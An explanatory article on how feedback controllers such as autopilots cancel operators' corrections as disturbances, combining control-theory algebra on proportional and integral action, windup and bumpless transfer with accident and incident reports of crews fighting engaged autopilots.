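# Operator Corrections Treated as Disturbances by Automatic Controllers

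## Setpoints, disturbances and how an airliner is trimmed

Automatic control uses machines to hold a quantity, such as temperature, speed or altitude, at a chosen value without a person's constant attention. Most automatic controllers use feedback, which means they measure the quantity, compare it with the target and act to reduce the difference. An operator who wants a different result can change the target, switch the controller off, or push against it while it runs. Pushing against it can go badly wrong, because a plain feedback controller cancels the operator's push along with everything else that moves the quantity off target.

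An airliner is approaching to land, slightly too high. The pilot pushes the control column forward to lower the nose, but the autopilot is on, in a mode for abandoning the landing and climbing away. The pilot's push moves one control surface on the tail, and the autopilot slowly turns a second, larger surface the other way. For a while the two effects roughly cancel, so the flight path shows little sign of the conflict, though the pilot has to push harder and harder. Eventually the larger surface has the stronger effect, engine thrust adds to the upward pitch, and the nose rises even with the column at its forward stop. *China Airlines Flight 140, B1816*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how an Airbus A300 crashed in broadly this way at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994, killing 264 people.

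AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now work on files and machines that people also change by hand. Does an agent working toward a fixed target treat a human correction as a new instruction, or undo it as the autopilot did?

### The parts of a feedback loop

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* (2017), the first chapter of a university textbook, names the parts of a control system using the usual teaching example, a house with a furnace and a thermostat. The temperature on the dial is the **setpoint**, the value the controller is meant to hold. A sensor measures the room temperature, and the controller subtracts this measurement from the setpoint to get the **error**. If the dial is at 65°F and the room is at 61°F, the error is 4°F. The **actuator** is the device that can change the controlled quantity, here the gas furnace.

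When the room is too cold, the controller opens the gas valve and the furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it. Once the temperature rises slightly past the setpoint, the controller shuts the valve, the room cools, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this a closed loop, or **feedback loop**, because the furnace's effect returns to the controller through the sensor. An open-loop heater would burn gas on a timetable without a thermometer, so the house would get cold on an unusually cold night.

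A **disturbance** is anything other than the controller's own action that pushes the controlled quantity away from the setpoint. In the house, it is mainly heat escaping through the walls and roof, and the textbook also lists wind and open doors. Resisting disturbances is a basic goal of control design, and feedback does it very well. In the textbook's model of a car's cruise control, a hill that slows the car by 5 mph without feedback slows it by only about 0.05 mph with feedback.

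Engineers use **authority** to mean the largest effect that a controller or an operator can have on the controlled quantity. The textbook requires the furnace to produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day. If one window is open on a mild afternoon, the furnace burns a little longer and the room stays near 65°F. If every window is open in a January gale, the room gets colder even though the furnace burns without a break. The controller follows the same rule on both days, but the temperature depends on whether the furnace or the weather has more authority.

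### What counts as a disturbance

Control engineers would call a householder's deliberate decision to air the bedroom a disturbance, although in ordinary speech the word means a nuisance. Electropedia's *disturbance variable* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines the term as an "undesired, independent and mostly unpredictable input variable acting from the outside". NIST's *Disturbance*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as an undesired change that "tends to adversely affect the value of a controlled variable". Neither definition mentions a cause, so a change a person makes by hand fits as well as a gust of wind does.

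Both definitions contain the word "undesired", but a deliberate action can still be a disturbance to the controller. In a simple loop, the setpoint is the only record of what anyone wants. Anything that moves the measurement away from the setpoint therefore produces an error, and the controller acts on it. The engineering text *Classical Control* gives the example of an office worker who opens a window to adjust their own body temperature and upsets the air conditioning for the whole building. Opening the window is a control action in the worker's loop and a disturbance in the building's. The word "disturbance" describes a signal's place in a particular loop, regardless of who caused the signal or why.

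The effect of a **correction**, meaning a deliberate human act to change what the automation is doing or has produced, depends on where it enters the control loop. Suppose the householder finds the bedroom stuffy and wants it at 60°F. Turning the dial down changes the setpoint, so the controller lets the room cool to 60°F. Opening the window instead leaves the setpoint at 65°F, so the controller burns gas to warm the room back up.

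Designers can give a controller other sources of information. The Pearson textbook describes thermostats that learn a household's preferred temperatures from its habits, so some human behavior can change the setpoint without anyone touching a dial. It also describes feedforward, in which the controller gets information about a change before an error appears. For instance, a power station can send its boiler controller advance notice of the daily rise in demand for electricity. A contact switch on the window frame that shuts off the heating would do something similar for the bedroom. Without an addition of this kind, the controller has only a thermometer reading and a setpoint. The textbook gives an example from one author's home, where a kitchen renovation put new ovens on the other side of the thermostat's wall. When dinner bakes on a cold day, the thermostat reads warm and the author's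 study gets too cold.

### Elevator, stabilizer and trim

Pitch is the up-and-down rotation of an aircraft's nose. The pilot controls it with the **elevator**, a movable surface along the rear edge of the horizontal tail. *Flight Controls*, a chapter of the FAA's handbook for pilots, explains the mechanics. In straight and level flight, the air normally pushes down on the tail. When the pilot pulls the column back, the elevator's rear edge goes up and the downward force grows. The tail drops, the aircraft rotates about its center of gravity, and the nose comes up. Pushing the column forward has the opposite effect.

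An aircraft flies hands-off only within a narrow combination of attitude, speed and power. Outside it, the pilot has to keep steady pressure on the column, which is tiring and leaves less attention for other tasks. **Trim** is the slow adjustment that removes the need for this pressure. The pilot normally sets the power and pitch first, then trims until the column needs no force. On small aircraft, the pilot usually trims with a small tab on the elevator's rear edge.

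Most jet transports are instead trimmed by pivoting the whole **horizontal stabilizer**, the main part of the horizontal tail, which lies ahead of the elevator. A motor drives a long screw that raises or lowers the stabilizer's front edge. *Bjorn's Corner*, a column on the aviation news site Leeham News, explains that airliners need a powerful trim device because they fly over a wide range of speeds and loadings, and because at very high speed the wing's lift shifts backward and can push the nose down strongly. Trimming with the elevator would use up travel that the pilot needs for maneuvering.

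The stabilizer's power comes mostly from its size. According to the Japanese investigators' report, the stabilizer and elevators on the A300 model that crashed at Nagoya have about three times the area of the elevators alone. Pivoting the stabilizer moves the elevators with it and changes the whole surface's angle to the air, while moving the elevators changes only the angle of the rear part. The investigators concluded that a degree of stabilizer movement has considerably more aerodynamic effect than a degree of elevator movement.

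In normal flight this difference in authority does no harm, because the two surfaces stay closely aligned. The stabilizer carries the steady load and the elevator handles short-term changes. An aircraft is **out of trim** when the stabilizer's setting opposes the attitude the pilot wants, so the pilot must apply a steady force to hold that attitude. If the stabilizer drifts toward nose-up while the pilot holds the nose level with forward pressure, the drift uses up the elevator's remaining travel, though the flight path may barely change. Once the elevator reaches its stop, any further nose-up movement of the stabilizer raises the nose.

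### Autopilot modes

An autopilot consists of one or more feedback controllers. In the simplest autopilots, instruments sense the aircraft's attitude and heading, a controller calculates the error, and small motors called servos move the control surfaces. The autopilot's **mode** determines which quantities it controls and where the setpoints come from. *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the FAA's guidance for manufacturers seeking approval of such equipment, defines a mode as a system configuration that corresponds to one behavior or set of behaviors.

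Three of the A300's modes show how much this can vary:

| Mode | What the autopilot tries to hold |
|---|---|
| Altitude hold | A fixed height |
| Land | A radio beam that slopes down to the runway |
| Go-around | A reference speed with the wings level, while the automatic throttle adds power for the climb |

In land mode, the setpoint is a height that falls steadily as the aircraft approaches the runway. In go-around mode, which crews use to abandon a landing, the aircraft uses extra power to climb. If the aircraft is slightly above the landing beam and the pilot pushes the column forward, the push reduces the error relative to the land-mode setpoint but creates an error relative to the go-around setpoint.

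Pilots therefore need to know which mode is active, which can be difficult because they aren't the only ones who change it. A pilot can choose a mode with a button, but the system can also return by itself to an earlier or default mode when the crew may not expect it. The flight director, which displays steering cues for a pilot flying by hand, has its own modes. Under FAA guidance for manufacturers, the autopilot should engage in a mode consistent with the one the flight director is already using. This avoids a sudden change of plan, but it also means that a pilot who switches on the autopilot can start a loop whose setpoint somebody chose earlier, possibly by accident.

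The autopilot can control pitch by moving the stabilizer as well as the elevator. Automatic movement of the stabilizer is called **auto-trim**. Like a pilot using the trim wheel, auto-trim ordinarily adjusts the stabilizer so that the elevator does not have to hold a constant deflection.

### Overriding and disengaging

To **disengage** an autopilot is to switch it off. The US regulation *Flight guidance system* (eCFR) requires a quick disengagement control on both control wheels, and the FAA's guidance adds that a pilot should be able to find it without looking and work it without changing grip. After disengagement, the autopilot no longer measures the error or acts on it, and the pilot flies the aircraft.

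The FAA's guidance defines an **override** of an autopilot as a crew action meant to "prevent, oppose, or alter an operation" of the system without first disengaging the function concerned. The control loop stays closed, so even if the pilot overpowers the elevator servo, the autopilot continues to measure an error and can still move the stabilizer.

The A300's operating manual described the override as protection for the pilot against abnormal autopilot behavior. In most modes, a push or pull of more than 15 kilograms (33 pounds) on the column also switched the autopilot off. But in land and go-around modes on the aircraft that crashed at Nagoya, the pilot could overpower the elevator, yet no amount of force would stop the auto-trim. The manual cautioned that "the autopilot override does not cancel the AP auto-trim orders" (AP is the autopilot), and that if the pilot counteracted the elevator,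 the autopilot would move the stabilizer to keep the aircraft on its scheduled path.

The trim switches on the control wheels had no effect in those two modes, so a pilot flying by column and switches had only the elevator, the weaker surface, to use against the stabilizer. Turning the large trim wheel on the center pedestal by hand would have disconnected the automatic trim, but the pilot had to think of doing it. In a letter to the FAA four months after the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board warned that pilots might not know that in some circumstances the autopilot "will work against them" if they try to fly manually (NTSB, 1994).

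In go-around mode, the A300's autopilot treated a forward push on the control column as a disturbance, but in another mode it treated the same push as a command. In that mode, called control wheel steering and also found on some other autopilots, the system converts the position of the pilot's controls into commands for the servos, so a forward push makes the autopilot's own motors lower the nose.

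Disengaging the autopilot stops the auto-trim but does not return the stabilizer to its earlier position. A pilot who overrides the autopilot for half a minute and then switches it off takes over an aircraft that is still out of trim, and has to retrim it before the elevator regains its normal range.

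## Control theory: what happens when a person pushes against a feedback loop

One line of algebra captures most of the struggle between a pilot and an engaged autopilot. Call the controlled quantity y, the automation's action u and the operator's push h, and suppose that the two efforts simply add up:

y = u + h

Engineers call the thing under control the **plant**, so h is a push on the plant. We can read y as the angle of an aircraft's flight path in degrees. The automation's setpoint, r, is 5, a climb, and the operator wants −3, a normal descent toward a runway. The model leaves out the response delays, speed changes and stalls of real aircraft. The trouble arises because the controller measures y but has no separate measurement of h, and the model keeps that feature.

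### Proportional control

The simplest kind of controller acts in proportion to the error, so that u = K(r − y). The constant K is the **gain**. Putting this into the first equation gives

y = K(r − y) + h

and collecting the terms in y gives

y = (Kr + h) / (1 + K)

With a gain of 9 and no push from the operator, y is 45/10, or 4.5. It stops short of 5 because a proportional controller needs some error to produce any action. If the operator pushes with −3, y falls only to 42/10, or 4.2, because u rises from 4.5 to 7.2 and cancels 2.7 of the 3 units. To bring y down to −3, the operator would have to push with −75 while the automation pushed back with 72.

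A push of h moves y by h/(1 + K), so the higher the gain K, the less the push moves y. With a gain of 1, a push of 3 moves y by 1.5. A proportional controller with low gain feels like a soft spring, a property that robot designers use in a method called impedance control.

Designers usually want the leftover error to be small, and they can shrink it, up to a point, by raising the gain. In the widely used textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) describe a process whose output ends up 0.5 short of a target of 1 when the gain is 1, and 0.17 short when the gain is 5. Higher gain also makes this process oscillate more, and at a gain of 8 it becomes unstable.

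### Integral action

In early controllers, somebody removed the leftover error by hand, by adjusting a constant called the reset value. **Integral action** does the same job automatically, by increasing the controller's effort for as long as any error remains:

du/dt = k(r − y)

The left side is the rate at which u changes. If k is 0.1 per second and the error is 1, u grows by 0.1 every second. u stops changing only when y equals r.

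Suppose y is at 5 and the operator applies a constant push of −3. Setting du/dt to zero gives y = r, and therefore u = r − h = 8. The automation's action settles at 8, which offsets the push and returns y to 5, so the push has no lasting effect on y.

The push does have a temporary effect. Solving the equation over time gives y = r + he^(−kt), so y drops at once from 5 to 2, recovers to 3.9 after 10 seconds and reaches 4.85 after 30. An operator who pushes for a second or two sees the expected response and could reasonably conclude that pushing works. Åström and Murray show that the error from a constant push, summed over time, is inversely proportional to the integral gain. Here the sum is 3/0.1, or 30, equivalent to moving y by one unit for 30 seconds, and doubling k would halve it.

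The result holds well beyond this simple model. Åström and Murray prove it for a controller with proportional and integral terms. If the controller's output and the error both settle at constant values, the integral of the error must be finite. A constant nonzero error would make the integral grow forever, so the error must be zero. The proof does not depend on the details of the plant, which can even be nonlinear.

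In a summary of classic control theory in *PCT and Beyond*, Moore (2016) points out that a suitable feedback loop compensates for disturbances without having to measure them. This is convenient when the disturbance is wind, because nobody has to fit a wind sensor. It also means that a standard loop has no signal that could indicate a person is pushing.

Integral action is common. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler and turbine units in Guangdong, China, in which 94.4% of the controllers combined proportional and integral action and another 3.7% also used the error's rate of change.

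Their proof does have one condition, which is that the system reaches a steady state. An operator who keeps pushing harder prevents that.

### A worked fight

Suppose the operator continuously adjusts the push to keep y at −3, much as a pilot presses harder whenever the nose begins to rise. The setpoint is still 5 and k is still 0.1 per second. The automation's action starts at 0, and the operator can push no harder than −15.

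The error is 5 − (−3) = 8, and it stays at 8 because the operator is holding y constant. The automation's action therefore grows by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 every second. To keep y at −3, the operator has to offset that growth, so the push after t seconds is −3 − 0.8t. It reaches the limit of −15 when 0.8t equals 12, after 15 seconds.

| Time | Automation's action (u) | Operator's push (h) | Result (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
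| 0 s | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 5 s | 4 | −7 | −3 |
| 10 s | 8 | −11 | −3 |
| 15 s | 12 | −15 | −3 |
| 15 s, operator lets go | 12 | 0 | 12 |

When the operator lets go, y jumps to 12, which is 7 above the automation's setpoint and 15 above the operator's target. This value is the automation's accumulated action, which the operator no longer opposes.

If the loop is still closed, the error is now −7, so the controller reduces u, and y returns to within one unit of 5 after about 20 seconds. If the operator switches the loop off at the moment of letting go, and u stays where it is, y remains at 12. If the operator switches it off while still pushing, u also stays where it is, and y stays at −3 only for as long as the operator can keep up a push of −15.

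### Why the fight stays hidden

The last column of the table stays at −3 for the whole 15 seconds. A colleague watching only the flight path would see a steady descent, even though the automation's action went from 0 to 12 and the operator ended up pushing with all their strength. The operator can feel the load growing but can't tell from that alone what is causing it.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a closely related problem in industrial plants, where operators supervise automatic equipment and are supposed to take over when something fails. Sudden breakdowns are fairly easy to spot, but automatic control can "camouflage" a gradual failure by counteracting the changes it causes, so the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control.

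The model shows how this works if a slow leak replaces the operator. Suppose the system starts in a steady state at y = 5 and the disturbance changes by −0.02 every second. The integral controller increases u to keep pace, and y settles at 4.8. If u has a limit of 20, y stays at about 4.8 for more than 12 minutes. Once u reaches its limit, the controller can no longer compensate and y begins to fall. Anyone watching u instead of y would have seen the leak within the first few minutes.

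Bainbridge concluded that the automation should also monitor for unusual movement of the variables. Bainbridge argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously" and should not copy the "graceful degradation" for which human operators were often praised, because failures are harder to detect when performance declines gradually under strain. In the worked fight, an alarm on the size of u, or on u and h pointing in opposite directions, would meet that standard.

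The paper also explains why a late takeover is hard even for a good operator. Manual skill fades without practice, so an operator who once moved a process smoothly to a new level may now set it oscillating. Knowledge of the current state also takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who takes over the model at 15 seconds most needs to know that u is at 12, which the reading of y doesn't show.

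These arguments come from process control, with some support from laboratory studies of attention and skill. Bainbridge did not measure how people and controllers work against each other. But the camouflage follows from the mathematics of the loop and would occur whether or not the operator was paying attention.

### Authority and escalation

Suppose the operator reaches −15 and holds the push there. The integral loop cancels this constant push as it would any other. The flight path rises from −3, passes 0 after about 5 seconds and approaches 5 as the automation's action approaches 20.

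That outcome requires the automation to have an authority of 20. If u were limited to 10, it would stop growing after 12.5 seconds, and the operator could hold y at −3 indefinitely with a push of −13. If the limit were 16, both sides would end up at full effort and y would stay at 1, which is neither side's target. So the side with more authority wins, regardless of which side is right. This may not be apparent at first, because the operator in the example acts faster than the automation and has complete control of y for the first 15 seconds. The A300's pilots at Nagoya had a similarly misleading advantage while the stabilizer was still moving.

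In *Living Control Systems* (1989), the engineer William Powers treated the person as a second controller. He argued for decades that human behavior is best understood as feedback control, and in a 1979 paper in this collection he described a conflict as two systems controlling the same quantity with different setpoints, so that one can eliminate its error only by leaving the other with an error.

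To see what follows, replace the operator in the model with an integral controller whose setpoint is −3 and whose k is also 0.1. The two controllers soon bring y to 1, halfway between their setpoints, and hold it there. Each has a remaining error of 4. Integral action responds to a remaining error by pushing harder, so one effort grows by 0.4 a second and the other grows by 0.4 a second in the opposite direction, without end. If the two controllers have different gains k₁ and k₂ and setpoints r₁ and r₂, each effort grows at a rate of

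k₁k₂(r₁ − r₂) / (k₁ + k₂)

As the second controller becomes very fast, the rate approaches 0.8 a second, which is the figure from the worked fight.

Doubling both gains leaves y at 1 and doubles the speed of the escalation. Powers made the general point that "the better the quality of control, the worse the consequences of conflict". When two controllers collide, he wrote, both efforts rise abruptly, and most of each increase only cancels the other. Two good controllers quickly reach their limits, while two sluggish ones would stay in mild conflict for a long time.

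*Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013), a blog post that quotes from Powers's 1973 book, includes his comparison of conflict between control systems to two people arriving at opposite sides of a swinging door. Two rocks that rolled against the door would come to rest, but each person notices the door moving the wrong way and pushes harder.

The algebra describes the automation's side of the conflict well, but it describes the operator's side only roughly, and only while the operator stays committed to the original target. The equations leave out that people get tired, change their minds or switch the automation off, and Powers himself expected people to leave conflicts that they keep losing. An electric motor does none of this unless a designer has provided for it. Powers was mainly interested in psychology and society, and he called his own conclusions about social life general and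 tentative.

People can also be disturbances in each other's loops. An introduction to the theory from the International Association for Perceptual Control Theory (IAPCT, 2022) gives the example of someone set on marrying, for whom disapproving parents and rival suitors are disturbances, though the parents would presumably see their objections as a correction.

### Force fights between actuators

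Two machines can push against each other in the same way, even when they have the same target. Airliners often have two actuators on one control surface, such as an aileron (the hinged panel near the wingtip that rolls the aircraft), so that one can still move the surface if the other fails. If the two actuators drive the surface toward even slightly different positions, they push against each other, which engineers call a **force fight**.

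Kowalski, Windelberg and colleagues (2018), in *Force Fight Compensation for Redundant Electro-Mechanical Flight Control Actuators*, studied the problem in electric actuators driving an aileron. The opposing force is approximately the stiffness of the attachments multiplied by the difference in position:

ΔF ≈ k · Δx

Here k is a stiffness, not the integral gain. The stiffness has to be high for the aileron to move precisely, so a tiny difference produces a large force. For instance, with a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per millimeter, a difference of a tenth of a millimeter would produce 2,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 200 kilograms, while the aileron would hardly move.

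The mismatch comes from ordinary imperfections. Kowalski and colleagues list position sensor errors, small variations in the screws that drive the actuators, mounting tolerances and backlash (free play in a mechanical joint). *Robust equalization of multi-lane electromechanical actuators* lists sensor drift as another possible cause, and mechanical stress and less accurate control among the results. Moog, an actuator manufacturer, had already told NASA in a study for the Space Shuttle program that actuators on a common surface had to share the force because the structural loads were massive.

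Kowalski and colleagues built a remedy that measures the fight directly, with a force sensor on each actuator. A feedback loop then shifts the two position setpoints until the difference in force disappears. This loop also uses integral action, this time to end the fight. A small neural network also learned how the mismatch varied with position and load. The network was doing almost all of the compensating by the end of training on a test rig built to match the aileron of a single-aisle airliner. It also adapted when the researchers added extra free play by mounting the actuators with loose bolts.

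The two actuators are supposed to be in the same position, so any opposing force between them is a fault and both can safely give way. Autopilot designers lack this advantage, because a force sensor on the pilot's control column can detect that the pilot and autopilot disagree but doesn't indicate which of them should yield.

### Windup and late disengagement

In the worked example, the automation's stored action grows by 0.8 for every second the operator pushes. An operator who gives up has 4 units to deal with after 5 seconds and 12 after 15. Disengaging late leaves the whole amount in place. To hold −3 without pushing, the operator would have to bring u from 12 down to −3. At 0.8 a second, that takes almost 19 seconds, longer than the 15 seconds of pushing.

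A related problem is **windup**, in which an actuator reaches its limit, or saturates, while the integral keeps growing inside the controller. Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control that meets a 6° hill after 5 seconds. The hill is so steep that the car slows down even at full throttle. The error persists, so the controller keeps raising the throttle command past the limit. The car is back at the right speed by 25 seconds, but the command is still above the limit, so the throttle stays wide open. The car overshoots the set speed and settles only at about 40 seconds.

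The same thing can happen when an operator pushes against the automation. Suppose the automation's action is limited to 10 and the operator holds y at −3 for 30 seconds, which takes a push that goes no lower than −13. The action stops at 10, but the controller's integral keeps growing to 24. When the operator lets go, y jumps to 10. The error is now −5, so the integral falls by 0.5 a second. It takes 28 seconds to get down to 10, and the automation's action doesn't begin to drop until then.

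**Anti-windup** methods prevent this. In the version that Åström and Murray describe, the controller compares the commanded action with what the actuator can deliver, and feeds the difference back to the integral. While the actuator is within its limits, the difference is zero and the feedback has no effect. Once the actuator saturates, the feedback holds the integral close to the limit, so the command starts to fall as soon as the error changes sign. In the cruise-control simulation, this removes the overshoot.

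Many industrial controllers do something simpler. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* documents one such product, whose integral term freezes when the output reaches its maximum or minimum and resumes when the output returns within those limits. The word "reset" in the title dates from when people adjusted the reset value by hand.

Anti-windup only partly helps when an operator pushes against the controller, because it responds to the automation's own limits and not to the operator's effort. In the last example, it would eliminate the 28-second wait, but y would still jump to 10 on release because the growth from 0 to 10 occurred within the actuator's normal range. If the limit were 20, ordinary anti-windup would do nothing during the first 15 seconds.

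### Bumpless transfer

An operator can keep the controller from counteracting a correction by taking the controller out of the loop first. Many controllers have a manual mode, in which the operator sets the output directly and the controller's calculation has no effect on the plant. The calculation may still continue in the background, and if its integral winds up while the operator is in charge, the plant gets a jolt when somebody switches back to automatic.

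**Bumpless transfer** means switching between manual and automatic control without such a jolt. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes AI agents supervising a simulated chemical process, gives the formula that its ordinary controllers use. Each controller's output is a fixed bias b, plus a proportional term Kₚe, where e is the error, plus an integral term I. At the moment of switching to automatic, the controller sets

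I = u_manual − b − Kₚe

Adding the other two terms back gives u_manual, so the first automatic output equals the last manual one. Suppose the operator has set the output to −3 by hand, the error is 8, the bias is 0 and Kₚ is 0.5. The integral starts at −3 − 0 − 4 = −7, and the controller's first output is 4 − 7 = −3.

Åström and Murray get a similar effect continuously. While the switch is in the manual position, the feedback path they use for anti-windup makes the controller's output follow the operator's. The match is close but not exact if an error remains. With an error of 8, an integral gain of 0.1 and a feedback gain of 2, the controller's output settles 0.4 away from the operator's.

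Sala (2023), in *Controladores PID con "tracking mode"*, a Spanish university lecture, treats anti-windup and bumpless transfer as remedies for the same problem. When the controller's output stops driving the plant because of saturation, manual control or standby, the integral accumulates an error it cannot correct. Giving the controller a signal of what is actually driving the plant solves the problem in all of these cases. A person leaning on a control column creates a harder version of the problem, because the controller's output is still driving the plant and the person supplies only part of the total effort.

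Bumpless transfer also leaves the conflict between the operator's correction and the setpoint unresolved. If the operator puts the output at −3 by hand, switches smoothly back to automatic and leaves the setpoint at 5, the flight path starts at −3 and climbs steadily toward 5. To keep it at −3, the operator also has to change the setpoint.

### Three ways to intervene

An operator who wants −3 from a loop set to 5 can change the setpoint, open the loop, or push on the plant.

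Changing the setpoint to −3 reverses the direction of the error, and an integral controller then brings y to −3 without any effort from the operator.

An operator who opens the loop, by disengaging the automation or putting it in manual, gains full control but must then correct for every gust of wind and deal with whatever action the automation had built up.

Only pushing on the plant reaches the controller as a disturbance, because it changes y while the loop stays closed and the setpoint stays the same, as the open window does in the heated house. Under proportional control with a gain of 9, moving the setpoint by one unit moves y by 0.9, but pushing on the plant with one unit of effort moves it by 0.1. With integral action, y eventually moves by the full change in setpoint, and a constant push eventually has no effect on it.

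Engineers rely on this difference when they connect controllers to each other. Åström and Murray explain that in large plants, higher-level controllers give setpoints to the simple controllers below them. Powers proposed the same structure for the nervous system, in which each level adjusts the targets of the level below it. If an upper level instead acted directly on the plant in opposition to the lower one, it would cause the escalation described above.

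A person can act as the upper level only if the controller has a setpoint that expresses what the person wants. The A300's go-around mode held a reference speed for a climb, and no value of that speed would have made the aircraft continue the landing. A crew that wanted to land had to change the mode or disengage the autopilot, but first they had to recognize what the automation was set to hold.

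## Incident reports: crews who fought an engaged autopilot

Before the Nagoya crash, at least three other Airbus crews had pushed against an engaged autopilot and lost control of the aircraft's pitch before recovering. The Japanese investigators' report, available online as the FAA's *Nagoya Accident Report* (2022), describes these flights in an appendix based on an Airbus technical note and the findings of Finnish and German investigators. Much fuller data exist for a similar incident in a Swedish-built turboprop in 2014.

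### Altitude hold, March 1985

On 1 March 1985, an A300-600 was descending on approach with its autopilot engaged. The autopilot went into altitude hold at 4,200 feet, the altitude the crew had selected. The crew, who evidently believed the autopilot was off, pushed the column forward to keep descending.

As the aircraft sank below 4,200 feet, the auto-trim moved the stabilizer nose-up to return it to that altitude. The stabilizer reached its electrical limit while the crew pushed the elevators to their nose-down stop. The nose rose to about 10° above the horizon. The crew reduced thrust, probably to lower the nose, and the speed fell to 119 knots. They then added power. Engines mounted under the wings tend to push the nose up when thrust increases, and the pitch reached 24°.

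A change of autopilot mode ended the conflict. In the new mode, the auto-trim moved the stabilizer back toward nose-down, the nose dropped and the speed recovered. A few seconds later the captain took over and trimmed by hand, which switched the autopilot off. Pushing or pulling the column would not have done so, because in 1985 this aircraft type had no such disconnect in any mode. In terms of the earlier algebra, the mode change gave the loop a new setpoint, and the loop then removed the trim it had built up, which did not happen for any of the later crews.

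This case has the least documentation of the group. Airbus wrote the note in November 1994, more than nine years after the event and seven months after Nagoya. The crew's belief that the autopilot was off is an inference.

### Go-around at Helsinki and Moscow

On 9 January 1989, the captain of an A300B4 approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered the go-around levers at 860 feet above the ground. The autopilot began a climb, and the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, added power. The captain disconnected the autothrottle, pulled the levers back and pushed on the column, hoping to spare the passengers an unpleasant pull-up.

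The captain pushed against the autopilot for 10 seconds, according to a 1995 summary by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA. In that time the stabilizer went from 5.5° to 8° nose-up. The autopilot then went off, either because the captain disconnected it or for some unknown reason. For several seconds the aircraft flew level at about 750 feet while the captain kept pushing, and both pilots were convinced the autopilot was still on.

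The captain abandoned the approach after all and selected go-around thrust. The extra thrust and the nose-up stabilizer raised the nose to 35.5°, even with the column fully forward, and the speed fell to 94 knots. The captain began turning the trim wheel by hand and told the first officer to continue. The aircraft started to recover at 2,250 feet and was back in normal flight at 1,540 feet.

The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a widely available web page about Nagoya, gives the wrong direction for the stabilizer, "eight degrees nose down". The same passage describes the auto-trim commanding nose-up movement, and the Finnish findings, the BEA and another FAA page, *Boeing 747-428B*, all give 8° nose-up. The nose-down figure also can't be right, because a stabilizer moving nose-down would have helped the captain lower the nose.

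Two years later, on 11 February 1991, an A310 of the East German airline Interflug came much closer to disaster. Air traffic control at Moscow told the crew to abandon their approach. They set a target altitude of 2,260 feet and engaged go-around mode at 1,275 feet above the ground. The aircraft was lightly loaded and climbed fast, so the pilot pushed on the column to slow the climb. The auto-trim moved the stabilizer the other way, until the elevators were at 14° nose-down and the stabilizer was at 12° nose-up.

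Force on the column could disconnect this aircraft's autopilot, but not during the first part of the go-around. At about 1,500 feet, the autopilot changed by itself to a mode for capturing the selected altitude. The pilot was still pushing on the column, so the autopilot switched off, leaving the stabilizer at 12° nose-up and the engines at high thrust.

The nose rose to 88°, almost vertical, and the speed fell to 30 knots. At 4,327 feet the aircraft stalled, meaning that the air no longer flowed smoothly over the wings and they lost much of their lift. It fell to 1,487 feet, climbed steeply and stalled again. Each climb went higher than the one before, and the fourth reached 11,755 feet. (The BEA's shorter summary counts only three stalls, each followed by a pull-out at 2.5 times the force of gravity.)

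Throughout, the crew thought the autopilot was still engaged and did not realize that the stabilizer was out of trim. They regained control at 8,715 feet, after reducing thrust in the fourth descent and accidentally activating the electric trim. The disconnect had worked as designed, but the trim had already run by then.

### Altitude hold near Sumburgh, December 2014

On 15 December 2014, lightning struck a Saab 2000 carrying 33 people near Sumburgh, in Shetland. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) used the flight data recorder and interviews with both pilots to give a nearly second-by-second account in its *Report on the serious incident to Saab 2000, G-LGNO* (2016).

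The captain had just broken off an approach because of bad weather, and the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet when lightning struck the aircraft. The captain then began pulling back on the column. The captain had flown an older Saab for years and had trained for a lightning strike that cut off the generators and the autopilot with them. The captain may have assumed that the same thing had happened here. Both pilots later remembered the autopilot disconnecting and its warning tone sounding, but the recorded data show that it stayed on.

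Over the next two and a half minutes, the aircraft climbed in steps to 4,000 feet while the autopilot trimmed nose-down to get back to 2,000. The trim switches on the control wheels did nothing while the autopilot was engaged. The pilots also tried an emergency trim switch, but it works only after the system detects certain failures, and the system had detected none. By 4,000 feet they were pulling with more than 80 pounds of force (36 kilograms), and the column was almost fully back.

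Unlike the Airbuses, the Saab has a fixed stabilizer. The column and the trim both move the elevators, and their effects add. At low speed, the column can command up to 24° of nose-up elevator, far more than the trim can oppose. The column's range shrinks as the aircraft speeds up, but the trim's does not. At 270 knots, full back column commands 6.4° nose-up, while full nose-down trim commands 10° nose-down. This kind of conflict can therefore arise whenever the automation has a slow means of control with more authority than the pilot's, even without a large second surface like the A300's stabilizer.

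The trim stopped just short of 9° nose-down, and the aircraft went into a dive. At 3,600 feet, with the nose 10° below the horizon, the autopilot switched off because a flight control computer had not received valid data from an air data computer, which measures speed and altitude, for roughly a tenth of a second or more. The pilots' pulling did not cause the disconnection. The trim switches now worked, and the pilots used them.

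The descent still peaked at 9,500 feet per minute, and the speed reached 330 knots, 80 above the limit. The aircraft began to climb again from about 1,100 feet above the sea. Without the data fault, the autopilot would have disconnected only a little later, when the nose reached 17° down, but at those rates of descent the aircraft would have lost roughly 100 feet with each second of delay.

After the recovery, the captain still believed the elevator controls were faulty, and disconnected the two pilots' columns from each other for the flight back to Aberdeen. The AAIB found only the brief data error and minor lightning damage. When Saab put the recorded elevator positions and engine settings into a simulation, the simulated aircraft climbed and dived much as the real one had. This is good evidence that the aircraft responded normally to its controls and that the opposing trim caused the dive.

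### Air France 072: the same conflict in thrust

A pilot can also fight an autothrottle. The BEA's *Report on the accident to the Air France Boeing 747-428 B* describes a night landing at Tahiti in September 1993. The copilot was flying by hand, with the autopilot off and the autothrottle on. The crew had left the flight system in a vertical navigation mode that started a go-around automatically at the end of the programmed descent. Neither pilot knew about this feature.

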